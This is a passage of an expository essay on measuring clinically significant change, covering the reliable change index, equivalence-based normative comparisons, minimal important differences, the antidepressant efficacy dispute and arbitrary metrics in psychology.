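People tend to seek therapy when they feel at their worst, and an unusually bad score is often partly due to bad luck that day. That bad luck is unlikely to recur, so the next score tends to be closer to the average even if the person has not changed. This is called regression to the mean, and the reliable change index does not correct for it.

Jacobson and Truax also estimate a client's true score as reliability × observed score + (1 − reliability) × group mean. On the scale in their example, a client who scores 25 has an estimated true score of 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 40, or 28. If the client scores 35 after therapy, the ordinary index is 10 ÷ 4.74, or 2.11, which counts as reliable. A rival formula, named after the psychometricians Gulliksen, Lord and Novick, measures the change from 28, which is 7 points, and divides it by a standard error of 4.5. The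 result is 1.56, which does not count as reliable.

This correction is accurate only to the extent that the group's average is informative about the client. If the client has scored about 25 every month for years, there is little reason to think that the true score is 28. Regression to the mean is also a less serious problem in a randomized trial than it looks, because it should affect treated and untreated clients about equally. It inflates both groups' rates of improvement much more than it distorts the difference between them.

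The choice of norms is harder to fix. Blampied asks which norms a researcher should use for people whose language or culture differs from that of the original sample, or for today's adolescents when the norms predate the internet. Evans complains that many papers omit the source of their norms. Published norms make studies easier to compare, but the published standard deviation and reliability may not be right for the clients being studied. Evans suggests that researchers who use published values also report the results using values from their own sample.

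Researchers even disagree about which kind of reliability to use. Evans recommends internal consistency, which measures how well the items in a questionnaire agree with one another on a single occasion. The alternative is the correlation between scores on two occasions, which is usually lower because it is also affected by real changes between them. If internal consistency were 0.90 and the correlation over time were 0.80, the minimum reliable change in the example would be 6.6 points using the first and 9.3 using the second. Blampied considers the question unresolved.

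### Rival formulas and newer models

Researchers have proposed many replacements for the index. Bauer, Lambert and Nielsen (2004), in *Clinical Significance Methods*, compared five methods on the same 386 outpatients and found that the choice of method affected how many seemed to have changed meaningfully. They recommended the Jacobson-Truax method, which gave a moderate estimate.

The Hageman-Arrindell method is usually the most conservative of the common alternatives. It accounts for the reliability of the change scores and draws each client's change towards the group's average change. Ferrer-Urbina, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of false positive and false negative rates of two indices*, tested it against the Jacobson-Truax index on simulated people. With normally distributed scores and samples of 25, the Jacobson-Truax index wrongly flagged between 14% and 30% of those who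 had not changed as having changed. They had expected about 5% from their threshold of 1.65, though the expected rate is 10% when errors in both directions are counted. Only the Hageman-Arrindell method had acceptable false positive rates, and the two methods missed real changes about equally often.

This counts against the index, but the simulation calculated reliability from internal consistency. Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues cite earlier work in which both methods had acceptable false-alarm rates when researchers calculated reliability from the correlation between scores over time. Ronk, Hooke and Page (2016), in *Validity of clinically significant change classifications*, found that the two methods' classifications of real patients were about equally valid.

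McAleavey (2024), in *When (not) to rely on the reliable change index*, concludes that the index is rarely the best method available. Blampied defends it on the grounds that it is simple, often gives similar results to more complicated methods, and has no rival with general support. Despite this simplicity, according to *Inconsistent Application of the Reliable Change Index in Clinical Psychology Trials*, researchers apply the index so differently from trial to trial that the resulting estimates of individual change are noisy.

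A more basic limitation is that the index uses the same standard error for everyone. Chalmers and Campbell (2025), in *Including Empirical Prior Information in the Reliable Change Index*, describe simulations in which this made the index flag too few changes at the extremes of a scale and often too many in the middle. Item response theory can avoid this problem because it estimates a person's level from the pattern of answers to individual questions and gives each estimate its own standard error. An earlier simulation study recommended this approach only for questionnaires with about 20 items or more.

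Chalmers and Campbell improved the detection of individual change on short questionnaires by adding information about the group. If most clients improved, their model's starting estimate is that each client did too. With five items, this sometimes raised the power to detect a true change by more than 10%. But if a client gets worse while the rest of the group improves, the model may hide the deterioration by moving that client's estimate closer to the others'. For clients who seem to be going against the trend, Chalmers and Campbell suggest also calculating an estimate without the group information.

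The choice of model also made a large difference in the Coping Power trial. Morgan-López classified each child's change once from simple total scores and once from a weighted model like the one for the veterans. The two methods agreed on only 43.6% of the children, hardly better than chance. The assumptions behind the total scores fitted the data poorly, which favours the weighted model, although the disagreement alone doesn't show which method was wrong.

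Models of this kind can also allow for questions that work differently in different populations, which is especially useful for comparing groups. Suppose men are less willing than women to report crying when equally depressed. A simple total score would make the men look healthier than they are, so they would reach the cutoff sooner. Part of the difference in recovery rates would come from the questionnaire, even if the same cutoff applied to everyone.

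## How can two groups be shown to be close enough?

Jacobson's method classifies clients one at a time. In *Normative comparisons for the evaluation of clinical significance* (1999), Philip Kendall and three colleagues asked about the whole group instead. After treatment, is its average close to the average of people without the problem? To answer yes, researchers need evidence that two groups are alike, and an ordinary significance test can't supply it. (An auditor who wants to conclude that a system treats two groups alike needs the same sort of evidence.)

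Finding no significant difference between two groups doesn't show that they are alike, because a small study can easily miss a large difference, as in the audit with 40 people per group. Suppose ten people without the problem average 50 on a questionnaire where higher scores mean worse symptoms, five treated clients average 54, and the standard deviation is 10 in both groups. The ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.48, but the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +14 points, so the treated group could still be much worse than normal.

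The shortcut also favours weak research, because the fewer people a researcher recruits, the more likely the groups are to be judged alike. *Individual versus group-based interventions*, a meta-analysis of programmes to increase physical activity, avoids this mistake by testing for equivalence after finding no significant difference between group and individual programmes. With outlying results removed, the test narrowly showed that the two were equivalent (p = 0.048).

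### Reversing the burden of proof

In an equivalence test, researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they will treat as negligible. They then assume the true difference is at least that large until the data show otherwise, whereas in an ordinary test they start by assuming there is no difference.

The usual procedure is a pair of one-sided tests that Donald Schuirmann published in 1987 for comparing drugs. There are two null hypotheses, because the treated group could be too far from normal in either direction:

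treated mean − normal mean ≥ margin

treated mean − normal mean ≤ −margin

Each has its own test statistic:

t₁ = (observed difference − margin) ÷ standard error

t₂ = (observed difference + margin) ÷ standard error

At the 5% level in a large sample, researchers reject the first null hypothesis if t₁ is below about −1.65, and the second if t₂ is above about 1.65. They can declare the groups equivalent only if they reject both.

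An easier way to get the same answer is to check whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −margin and +margin. The interval can be 90% instead of 95% because each test concerns only one end of it, and a 90% interval leaves 5% beyond each end. The true difference can't be beyond both margins at once, so the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is no more than 5%.

Suppose the invented study had been ten times as large, with 100 people in the normal group and 50 in the treated group. The means are still 50 and 54, and both standard deviations are 10. The standard error is 10 × √(1/100 + 1/50), or 1.73, and the 90% interval runs from 1.1 to 6.9 points.

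| Margin | t₁ | t₂ | Equivalence shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | −3.46 | 8.08 | yes |
| 5 points | −0.58 | 5.20 | no |

The ordinary test gives 4 ÷ 1.73, or 2.31, with a p-value of 0.02. With a margin of 10, the two groups are therefore equivalent and also significantly different. Both results can be true because the difference is probably not zero and probably smaller than 10.

With a margin of 5 points, the data show neither that the groups are equivalent nor that the difference exceeds 5 points. If the true difference were 4 points, a study of this size would show equivalence only about 14% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take roughly 1,240 people per group. Unlike the shortcut, which favors small studies, an equivalence test gives researchers a reason to recruit more people.

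### Kendall's normative comparison

Kendall and his colleagues turned this test into a procedure for judging treatments. Researchers start by choosing a normal sample, either from published norms or by collecting scores from people who resemble the clients in age, background and so on. They then set a margin. Kendall's group suggested one standard deviation of the normal scores as a rule of thumb, but also allowed for margins based on published cutoffs or on a percentage of a group's mean. Next come the equivalence test and an ordinary test of the same two means. Finally, the researchers read the two results together:

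| | Significant difference | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence shown | There is a difference, but it is smaller than the margin | The groups are close enough, with no detectable difference |
| Equivalence not shown | The groups differ, possibly by more than the margin | The data are too imprecise to settle the matter |

*Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, which compares two waves of surveys in 43 countries, has examples of both results in the top row. The strictness of social norms fell significantly, but the change was negligible because its 90% interval, −0.047 to −0.009, was well inside a margin of 0.08. For another measure, metanorms, the interval was −0.001 to 0.012 and the margin was 0.05, so the change was negligible and not significant.

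Beat the Blues, a computer-based therapy for depression, belongs in the bottom left. Its 244 clients improved a great deal, from an average of 24.2 to 15.8 on a depression questionnaire, but the normal sample averaged 7.4, with a standard deviation of 6.6. These figures give a 90% interval of about 6.9 to 9.9 points for the remaining difference, which is entirely beyond a margin of one standard deviation.

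Results in the bottom left are sometimes less clear. Dick, Comer and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful Associations Redux*, studied language and cognition in more than 11,000 American children. Among the bilingual children, those who used their other language more had significantly smaller English vocabularies (p < 0.0001). But the 90% interval touched the margin, so the researchers could not tell whether the association was negligible or large enough to matter.

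Treating a nonsignificant difference as evidence of equivalence is most misleading when the confidence interval extends past the equivalence margin. *Yoga vs Cognitive Processing Therapy for Military Sexual Trauma–Related Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* found no significant difference in change scores between the two therapies, and almost every interval was inside the margin of 10 points. But on one questionnaire at three months, the interval extended slightly past the margin, so the trial showed neither a difference nor equivalence for that outcome.

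Nasiakos, Cribbie and Arpin-Cribbie (2010), in *Equivalence-based Measures of Clinical Significance*, describe how Kendall and two colleagues applied the procedure to treatments for children with conduct disorder. Of 50 sets of scores after treatment, 16 were equivalent to normal and not significantly different from it, 32 were significantly different and not equivalent, and 2 were neither equivalent nor significantly different. Nearly all the groups had changed reliably, so most of the treatments had helped but had not brought the average child back to normal.

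### Repairing the procedure

Robert Cribbie, a psychologist at York University in Toronto, and his colleagues did much of the later work on normative comparisons. *Evaluating clinical significance through equivalence testing* (Cribbie and Arpin-Cribbie, 2009) identified several problems with the original version.

The simplest explanation is that Kendall's group thought one of the two one-sided tests was enough when the margin is the same in both directions. But the two test statistics are equal in size and opposite in sign only if the observed means are identical. In the invented example with a margin of 5, an analyst who ran only the second test would get a statistic of 5.20 and wrongly declare the groups equivalent.

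A more serious problem is that the original test assumes scores vary equally in both groups. Treated groups are often small and varied, because some clients recover and others don't, while normal samples can be huge and fairly uniform. Pooling the variances gives the larger sample most of the weight, which makes the standard error too small. Suppose 1,000 normal people have a standard deviation of 10 and 25 treated clients have one of 15. The pooled standard error is 2.1, but Welch's version, which keeps the variances separate, gives 3.0. If the treated group is 5.5 points worse than normal and the margin is 10, the pooled test shows equivalence and Welch's version doesn't.

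The choice of test matters in practice. When Nasiakos and colleagues tested 15 treatments for depression with a margin of one standard deviation, 11 were equivalent to normal by Kendall's test but only 5 by the Welch version. Every treatment with before-and-after scores had produced significant improvement.

Cribbie and Arpin-Cribbie also saw no point in running the ordinary test after treatment, since with a large enough normal sample it will always find a difference. They used it before treatment instead, to check that the clients differed from normal. This seems right, although a reader who has the confidence interval can see both results.

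Their last change was to use three margins instead of one. Equivalence within half a standard deviation is "definitive", within one it is "probable", and within one and a half it is "potential". They applied these margins to a trial of online therapy for perfectionism in students. On a measure of perfectionistic thoughts, the average score of the 29 treated students fell from 66.1 to 50.2, compared with a normal average of 47.4, while untreated students stayed at about 70. The 90% interval for the treated students' remaining difference from normal was −2.7 to 8.5 points. Its upper end was just above the 8.4-point margin for definitive equivalence, so the result was "probable".

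The Welch version can still be inaccurate when scores are badly skewed or include extreme values, as symptom scores often do. *Evaluating Clinical Significance* (Van Wieringen and Cribbie, 2014) proposed dropping the highest and lowest 20% of scores in each group before comparing the means. In simulations, this trimmed test usually kept the rate of false declarations of equivalence closer to 5%. It also had more power when scores were not normally distributed, in one case 39% instead of 20%. The trimmed test is a better guide to the typical client, but it may drop the clients who got worse, so researchers still need to look separately at the people for whom the treatment failed.

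The trimmed test also requires every person's score, which researchers rarely publish. For *Assessing clinical significance using robust normative comparisons*, Mangardich and Cribbie (2015) contacted 99 authors who had published depression studies and obtained six datasets. These contained 18 sets of scores from treated groups, and 15 showed significant improvement. With a margin of one standard deviation, 12 were equivalent to normal by the older tests and 10 by the trimmed test.

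Few researchers use normative comparisons, and about half of those who try get them wrong. In *Group Level Clinical Significance*, Cribbie, Arpin-Cribbie and colleagues searched for treatment studies from 2000 to 2011 and found 23 that claimed to use Kendall's method. They found 162 that used the Jacobson-Truax method in just two years. Of the 23, only 12 had used Kendall's method correctly, and most of the other 11 had not run an equivalence test. Five of the 12 correct studies did not report the margin, which readers need to interpret a claim of equivalence.

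### How close is one standard deviation?

Of the seven studies that reported a margin, six used one standard deviation and one used two. Kendall's group had suggested one standard deviation only as a guideline, but researchers came to use it out of habit, and Mangardich and Cribbie admit that their own use of it was somewhat arbitrary.

A margin of one standard deviation is also generous. If a treated group's average is one standard deviation worse than normal, its average client has worse symptoms than about 84% of normal people. Researchers in other fields have been much stricter. *Placebo by Proxy in Neonatal Randomized Controlled Trials* used a margin of 5 points, or 0.3 standard deviations, to compare the IQs of two groups of five-year-olds. A margin of one standard deviation would have been 15 points, a difference few parents would call negligible.

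With a margin this wide, a group can count as normal before treatment starts. In the perfectionism trial, the treated students began 4.6 points above normal on a scale measuring concern over mistakes. Based on the published figures, the 90% interval for that difference was 2.1 to 7.0, just inside the one-standard-deviation margin of 7.04. The students also differed significantly from normal, so the ordinary test before treatment doesn't reveal that they already counted as normal. Researchers could detect this by running the equivalence test before treatment as well as after.

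Something similar happened in Mangardich and Cribbie's data. A guided self-help group improved by only 1.5 points on one depression questionnaire, from 24.5 to 23.0, which was not significant. The older tests still classed it as equivalent to a normal group that averaged 16.0, because the margin was more than 12 points.

Using several margins shows how much the result depends on the margin. Of the 15 depression treatments that Nasiakos and colleagues tested with the Welch version, 1 returned clients to normal with a margin of half a standard deviation, 5 with a margin of one, and 10 with a margin of one and a half. Someone still has to decide which margin is small enough to be negligible, and that depends on how the remaining symptoms affect people's lives.

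The choice of normal sample can matter just as much. Cribbie and Arpin-Cribbie recommend using people without any clinical diagnosis, but samples of the general population usually include some people with the disorder. Including them makes the test easier to pass because it moves the normal average towards the clients' average and increases the standard deviation, which widens the margin.

Van Wieringen and Cribbie warn against judging depressed clients from the community by the standard of university students, who have high rates of depression. Mangardich and Cribbie nevertheless used 184 students as their normal group, after an equivalence test had found them similar enough to published norms. On the Beck Depression Inventory, a common questionnaire, the students averaged 9.6 (standard deviation 8.8), compared with 6.3 (standard deviation 6.9) in the published norms. With a margin of one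 standard deviation, a treated group's average must be below 18.3 to count as close enough to the students, but below 13.2 to count as close enough to the published norms.

One group of teenagers with symptoms of depression was given a self-help book and finished with an average score of 14.4. The group was equivalent to the students but could not have been equivalent to the published sample. Only 9% of the teenagers had recovered by the Jacobson-Truax criteria. A group's average can be close to normal while few of its members have changed much, especially if their symptoms were fairly mild to begin with.

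A normal average on one questionnaire is also a narrow basis for calling people normal. *Clinical Equivalence*, a commentary on the idea, argues that claims of equivalence to normal need standardized measures of all relevant outcomes, across different settings and raters, with trained clinicians involved in the assessment. Because a normative comparison uses scores from a single point in time, it can't show whether clients will relapse.

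For some conditions, normal functioning is the wrong goal. Besides autism, Cribbie and Arpin-Cribbie give the example of people with two diagnoses, especially when one is a medical problem. For these patients, a failed equivalence test would be a poor reason to withhold a helpful treatment.

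## What is the smallest difference that patients notice?

A margin of one standard deviation depends on how widely scores vary among people without the problem, and researchers can calculate it without consulting patients. Researchers who study quality of life asked patients directly how much change matters to them.

Jaeschke, Singer and Guyatt (1989), in *Measurement of health status Ascertaining the minimal clinically important difference*, proposed a measure that many of them now use. The minimal important difference is the smallest change in an outcome that patients regard as important. Under the original definition, the change also had to be large enough to justify altering the patient's treatment, setting aside side effects and cost. (Guyatt later recommended dropping "clinically" from the name, to take the focus off clinical interpretations.)

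In three studies, people with chronic heart and lung disease answered questions about breathlessness, fatigue and emotional function on seven-point scales. The smallest important change was about half a point per question, or about five points in total on a questionnaire with ten such questions.

### Asking patients whether they feel better

Researchers call this method anchor-based. It ties a score that is hard to interpret to an outside measure, the anchor, that people readily understand. The usual anchor is the patient's own rating of how much they have changed, and the method has four steps:

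1. Patients complete the questionnaire before treatment and again afterwards.
2. On the second occasion, they also rate how much they have changed, from "much worse" to "much better".
3. The researchers sort the patients by this rating and average the score changes in each group.
4. The average change among patients who feel a little better is the estimate of the minimal important difference.

The table shows invented results for 200 patients.

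| Patient's rating of change | Patients | Average improvement in score | Patients who improved by 6 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 40 | 21 | 39 |
| A little better | 60 | 9 | 39 |
| No change | 60 | 2 | 18 |
| A little worse | 25 | −6 | 2 |
| Much worse | 15 | −14 | 0 |

The estimate here is 9 points, but other calculations from the same data give 7 or 6. Patients who noticed no change also improved by 2 points, so some researchers would subtract that and report 7. Others would use the cutoff that best separates patients who feel better from everyone else, which is 6 points. That cutoff picks out 78 of the 100 who feel better and wrongly includes 20 of the 100 who don't.

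No threshold is right for every patient. Of the 60 who felt a little better, 21 improved by less than 6 points, and 18 of those who noticed no change improved by 6 points or more. Feeling "a little better" may also not amount to an important change, since a patient can notice a slight improvement and not care much about it.

The method also does not account for measurement error. If the smallest reliable change on this questionnaire were 12 points, a patient could improve by 9 points, an important change, and nobody could tell from the scores whether the improvement was real.

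### Rules based on spread or error

Many researchers skip the anchor and use a distribution-based method, which needs only the scores themselves. There are two common rules. One sets the minimal important difference at half a standard deviation, and the other sets it at one standard error of measurement, the typical size of the error in a single score. If the standard deviation is 12 and the reliability is 0.75, they agree:

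half a standard deviation = 12 ÷ 2 = 6

one standard error of measurement = 12 × √(1 − 0.75) = 6

Half a standard deviation became popular partly because many anchor-based estimates happen to fall near it. It may be a reasonable rough guess for a new questionnaire, but neither rule measures importance. If the researchers raised the questionnaire's reliability to 0.91, the standard error of measurement would fall from 6 points to 3.6, but the smallest change that patients care about would stay the same. Similarly, a trial that recruits only people with similar symptoms will have a smaller standard deviation than one that recruits all comers, so the half-a-standard-deviation rule will give a lower threshold for the same patient.

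In *The minimal detectable change cannot reliably replace the minimal important difference*, Turner, Schünemann and colleagues drew that conclusion from comparing the two kinds of threshold on two quality-of-life questionnaires and two doctor-rated disease indices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar view. In *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2023), a draft guidance for companies that run trials, the agency accepts distribution-based methods as information about measurement variability, but considers them insufficient as the only basis for a threshold because they do not directly incorporate patients' views.

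### Why published values differ

Jayadevappa (2017) reviewed estimates for 10 general and 80 disease-specific questionnaires and found that anchor-based and distribution-based methods gave different values. Estimates can vary widely even for one questionnaire. The Bournemouth Questionnaire measures the effects of back and neck pain on a scale from 0 to 70. Hurst and Bolton (2004), in *Assessing the Clinical Significance of Change Scores Recorded on Subjective Outcome Measures*, gave it to 165 back patients and 100 neck patients before and after chiropractic treatment. A cutoff of 14 points best identified the back patients who reported a noticeable and worthwhile improvement, and the best cutoff for neck patients was 9.

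In another sample of neck patients, the cutoff was 13 points. That study used the reliable change index instead of patients' ratings, and it left out the √2 that Christensen and Mendoza had added to the formula. Including the √2 would have raised the cutoff to about 18, twice the cutoff based on patients' ratings.

One reason for such differences is how ill people are at the start. In earlier research on chronic pain, a drop of about 30% on a scale from 0 to 10 best identified the patients who felt they had improved. That is 2.4 points for someone who starts at 8 but only 1.2 for someone who starts at 4, so the threshold in points tends to be higher in studies with sicker patients. But percentages treat improvement and deterioration differently. If one patient's score rises from 5 to 10 and another's falls from 10 to 5, the average change is zero, but the average percentage change is +25%.

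Few people can accurately recall how much pain they were in three months ago, so they may answer a question about change by reporting how they feel today. A patient whose pain has fallen from 8 to 5 but who is having a bad day may say that nothing has changed. Researchers can instead ask patients to rate their current pain at the start and again later, then calculate the change. Another solution is to ask patients to compare themselves with other patients instead of with their own past, as was done with chronic lung disease patients in *Assessing the minimal important difference in symptoms*.

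The estimate also depends on the choice of anchor. Hurst and Bolton counted only patients who felt "better" or "much better", which is a stricter standard than "a little better". In the invented table, requiring patients to feel "much better" would raise the estimate from 9 points to 21. The threshold for getting better may also differ from the threshold for getting worse, and Tubach and co-authors cite evidence in the *Journal of Rheumatology* that it does. They also distinguish feeling better from feeling well. A patient with severe arthritis can improve by an important amount and still find their condition unacceptable.

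### From one patient to a difference between groups

The minimal important difference usually comes from changes within individual patients, but researchers often apply it to the difference between two group averages, which is a different quantity. If treated patients improve by an average of 3 points more than patients on a placebo, and the minimal important difference is 10, the treatment may still make an important difference to some patients.

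Suppose the placebo group improves by 8 points on average and the treated group by 11, with a standard deviation of 8 in both. If the changes follow a normal distribution, 40% of the placebo group and 55% of the treated group improve by at least 10 points. The treatment therefore helps 15 more people in every hundred reach the 10-point threshold, even though the average difference between the groups is only 3 points. Doctors would need to treat about seven patients for one more to reach it.

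Comparing the shares of patients who cross a threshold is called a responder analysis. Its result is closer to what a patient deciding on treatment wants to know than a difference in averages is. But like any use of a cutoff, it discards information, so a trial needs more patients. If the threshold is 10 points, it also counts a patient who improves by 9 as a failure and one who improves by 10 as a success.

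A more serious problem is that a responder analysis can make a small benefit look large. In the example, the treatment might have given every patient 3 extra points. The additional 15 responders would then be people who would have improved by 7 to 10 points anyway and reached the threshold only because of the treatment. The shares of responders could also be the same if the treatment helped a minority a great deal and the rest not at all, so the number of responders doesn't show which of these happened.

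### The antidepressant dispute

The long argument over antidepressants is largely about this problem. Kirsch, Deacon and colleagues (2008), in *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, used the US Freedom of Information Act to obtain trial results that drug companies had submitted to the FDA. The companies had not published all of these trials, and the unpublished ones tended to be less favourable to the drugs. For two of the six drugs, the FDA's files lacked average scores for some failed trials, so Kirsch and colleagues excluded those drugs from the main analysis, which covered 35 trials of the other four drugs, with 5,133 patients.

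The trials measured depression on the Hamilton scale, a clinician's rating that usually runs from 0 to 52. Patients on a drug improved by 9.60 points and patients on a placebo by 7.80. The difference of 1.80 points was easily statistically significant, but patients on a placebo improved about four-fifths as much as those on a drug. The UK's National Institute for Clinical Excellence (NICE), which writes treatment guidelines, had used 3 points as its criterion for clinical significance, well above the difference in the trials. The standardized difference was 0.32, which also fell short of NICE's alternative criterion of 0.50.

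The criterion at least applied to a difference between groups, but its basis is weak. Half a standard deviation is a distribution-based rule, and the two versions of the criterion don't match, so a drug could pass one and fail the other. Half a standard deviation is about 3.8 points, based on the spread of scores in a later and much larger set of trials.

That larger set comes from a 2022 analysis by Stone and colleagues, which the essay *The Case for Antidepressants in 2022* cites in defence of the drugs. The analysis used the individual scores of 73,388 people in 232 trials that companies submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2016. The average gap was 1.75 points, almost exactly what Kirsch and colleagues had found.

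Stone and colleagues then examined whether this was a small benefit for everyone or a large benefit for a few. They used a mixture model, which treats the full range of outcomes as a blend of several bell curves and estimates what share of people belongs to each. Three curves gave the best overall account of the data:

| Type of response | Average improvement | Share on a drug | Share on a placebo |
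|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 16.0 points | 24.5% | 9.6% |
| Non-specific | 8.9 points | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Minimal | 1.7 points | 12.2% | 21.5% |

Weighting each average by its share of patients gives an overall improvement of 9.8 points on a drug and 8.0 on a placebo, so the model reproduces the small average gap. But it implies that about 15 more patients in every hundred have a large response on a drug. Unlike a responder analysis, the model can test for a uniform benefit, which would shift the curves themselves. Letting the curves' averages differ between drug and placebo did not improve the fit.

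This is fairly good evidence that the benefit is uneven, but it doesn't show who benefits or by how much. The shares in the table would be the same if 15% of patients moved up to a large response, some all the way from a minimal one, or if about a quarter moved up by one category, gaining roughly 7 points each. All of this assumes that bell curves describe the underlying groups.

Other researchers had looked for an uneven benefit by checking whether outcomes vary more on a drug than on a placebo. That check would probably miss the pattern in the table, because the three curves give almost the same standard deviation for both groups, about 7.4 points on a drug and 7.3 on a placebo. *The Case for Antidepressants in 2022* also describes an earlier mixture model, which suggested that about 20% of patients benefited from escitalopram but not from a placebo.

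Sceptics have another explanation for the gap. Side effects may reveal to patients that they are taking the real drug, which could strengthen the placebo effect. Stone and colleagues could not rule this out, but they found that drugs with more noticeable side effects, such as mirtazapine and trazodone, did not have larger average effects, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

The two sides have also disagreed about severity. Kirsch and colleagues found that the gap met NICE's criterion only where patients started above 28 points, and attributed this to a weaker response to placebo among the most depressed patients. *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, a sceptical commentary, stressed the same point. But only one of the samples had an average score outside the "very severe" range, so the data contained little information about milder depression.

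According to *The media and intellectuals' response to medical publications*, the paper received wide newspaper coverage, and two other groups reanalysed its data and reported different results. In *No role for initial severity on the efficacy of antidepressants*, Fountoulakis, Veroniki and colleagues (2013) applied several statistical methods to the same trials and found that initial severity did not influence efficacy. A later analysis of individual patients' data also found no influence. Stone and colleagues found a small one, with an estimated gap that rises from 1.1 points for patients who start at 16 to 2.5 for those who start at about 30, which is still less than 3.

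The dispute was still open in 2025 and 2026. Kirsch's and Stone's figures for the average gap differ by only 0.05 points, so the disagreement is mainly about whether so small an average can hide a worthwhile benefit for a minority, and whether that benefit comes from the drug itself. *Restoring STAR*D*, a 2025 reanalysis of the largest treatment study of outpatients with depression, belongs to a series that found much lower remission rates than the original investigators had reported. These rates help show how well patients do in ordinary care, but STAR*D had no placebo group, so they can't show how much of the improvement the drugs cause.

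The 3-point criterion seems a poor way to judge whether a treatment is worthwhile. An average gap of 1.75 points is good evidence that most patients don't benefit greatly, but it does little to rule out a large benefit for some. A threshold on a depression scale also leaves out side effects, which affect whether a 15% chance of a large response is worth having.

### What the FDA recommends

The FDA's guidance on the question is still a draft. *Update on FDA's COA Qualification Program, ISTAND Program, and Patient-Focused Drug Development* (Reasner, Sekar and Bent, 2026), presented in April 2026, listed only the April 2023 draft. The FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, which runs to 20 October 2026, includes no final version. The draft does not bind companies or the agency.

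The FDA prefers the term "meaningful score difference" for a difference between two scores that patients would regard as meaningful. It recommends that companies use several anchors and report a range of thresholds instead of a single number, with a wider range when the anchors disagree. They should choose the range before the main trial, ideally using data from other patients. If the threshold depends on how ill patients are at the start, companies can use different values for different starting scores.

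For a scale with many possible scores, the FDA generally advises against making a responder analysis the main test, except when a response means reaching a clearly defined and important state, such as the complete disappearance of symptoms. Companies can still show how many patients cross a threshold by plotting, for each possible amount of change, the share of patients in each group who exceed it. The graph can help readers see whether a small average difference comes from a slight shift in everyone's scores or a larger shift in some patients' scores.

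The FDA allows companies to compare the average difference between groups with the range of thresholds, provided that the thresholds don't depend much on starting scores. In its example, the thresholds run from 3 to 5 points and the whole 95% confidence interval for the treatment effect lies above 5. The agency regards this as a strong sign that most patients would consider the average effect meaningful. This seems reasonable as long as nobody draws the opposite conclusion from an average below the thresholds. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, reports that the drug company AstraZeneca asked the FDA to acknowledge that the right threshold could differ for a change in one person, a change in a group and a difference between groups.

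A second approach in the draft divides the scale into regions that correspond to different experiences. Suppose two groups finish a trial with average scores of 40 and 60 on a 100-point measure of mobility. If earlier research has shown that people who score 40 typically have "much difficulty" walking up a flight of stairs and people who score 60 have "little difficulty", a reader can judge the 20-point difference without knowing anything else about the scale.

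## Do these measures show that people's lives changed?

We can interpret the scores in the FDA's mobility example because earlier research has shown how well people with each score can climb a flight of stairs. Few psychotherapy questionnaires have similar research linking scores to daily activities. A client's change still counts as "clinically significant" if their score improves reliably and crosses the cutoff, whether or not anyone has checked for changes in the client's daily life.

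In a 1999 commentary, Kazdin complained that the meaning of these measures was ambiguous. He argued that a cutoff on a symptom scale is only a guess about everyday life until researchers test it, and that calling a measure "clinically significant", or using it because everyone else does, doesn't test it. The title of his 2001 article, *Almost clinically significant (p < .10)*, is a joke about researchers who call a p-value of 0.08 "almost significant". He thought the measures themselves might only be approaching clinical significance.

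Researchers mostly measure symptoms, but people often seek help for other reasons. Adults tend to refer children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) for treatment because the children are failing at school or fighting with their friends, and less often because they fidget. A symptom scale can miss quality of life and impairment, which is how far a problem stops someone from doing ordinary things. It also leaves out social impact, such as days off work or visits to emergency departments. Kazdin wanted researchers to measure social impact and to match their measures to the goals of therapy.

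### Scores with no known meaning

Blanton and Jaccard made a more general version of this criticism in *Arbitrary Metrics in Psychology* (2006). They call a scale's metric arbitrary when nobody knows where a given score places a person on the underlying dimension, or how much real change one point represents. For example, a score of 35 on a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 50 doesn't by itself show whether someone is seriously ill or has few signs of depression.

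A scale can be perfectly reliable and valid and still produce scores that readers can't interpret. Blanton and Jaccard imagine a measure of height that adds 200 to a height in feet and multiplies the result by 40. A score of 8,400 means nothing to a reader who doesn't know the formula, but it starts to make sense once they learn that a one-storey house scores 8,800, their father 8,240 and a newborn baby 8,060.

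Researchers often compare scores with norms to give them meaning, but this only changes the units. A person who loses one standard deviation of weight may have lost 10 pounds or 50. Similarly, a patient whose depression score falls from 2.5 standard deviations above the population average to 1.5 is closer to average, but we still don't know what the patient can now do. The objection applies to Jacobson's cutoffs a and b and to Kendall's margin of one standard deviation. Blanton and Jaccard object less to cutoff c, which could be tied to real events if membership in the clinical or healthy group is a good proxy for them. Researchers need to check this for each pair of groups.

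The objection also applies to Cohen's d, as the two-pound weight loss shows. In Blanton and Jaccard's similar example, a one-dollar gap in average salary between male and female professors counts as a large effect if salaries hardly vary.

As with the panic attacks, a result in familiar units doesn't show whether people's lives changed. A fall from ten migraines a month to nine is easy to understand, but someone still has to find out whether it makes a noticeable difference to patients.

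Blanton and Jaccard's other main example is the Implicit Association Test, which uses reaction times to measure hidden racial preferences. On its website, 43% of visitors received the result "strong automatic preference for White people". The thresholds for "slight", "moderate" and "strong" came from Cohen's labels for effect sizes (0.2, 0.5 and 0.8), and as of 2006 no published study had linked them to discriminatory behaviour. In 2003 the website moved to thresholds equivalent to roughly 0.3, 0.7 and 1.3, which changed the label for a score of 1.0 from "strong" to "moderate".

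The remedy is slow because researchers have to choose events that matter in people's lives, persuade their colleagues that those events matter, and collect data on which scores go with which events before they can agree on thresholds. For example, they might reserve the label "strong depression" for scores that go with a high risk of attempting suicide. Blanton and Jaccard add that the same score could go with different events after therapy than before, because therapy may change how clients interpret the questions or make them more eager to give answers that sound healthy.

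In a comment in the same issue of *American Psychologist*, Kazdin applied the argument to official lists of evidence-based treatments. A treatment usually gets listed by beating a control condition on scales of this kind, so it can be on the list even if no one knows whether it improves patients' daily lives.

### Testing the link

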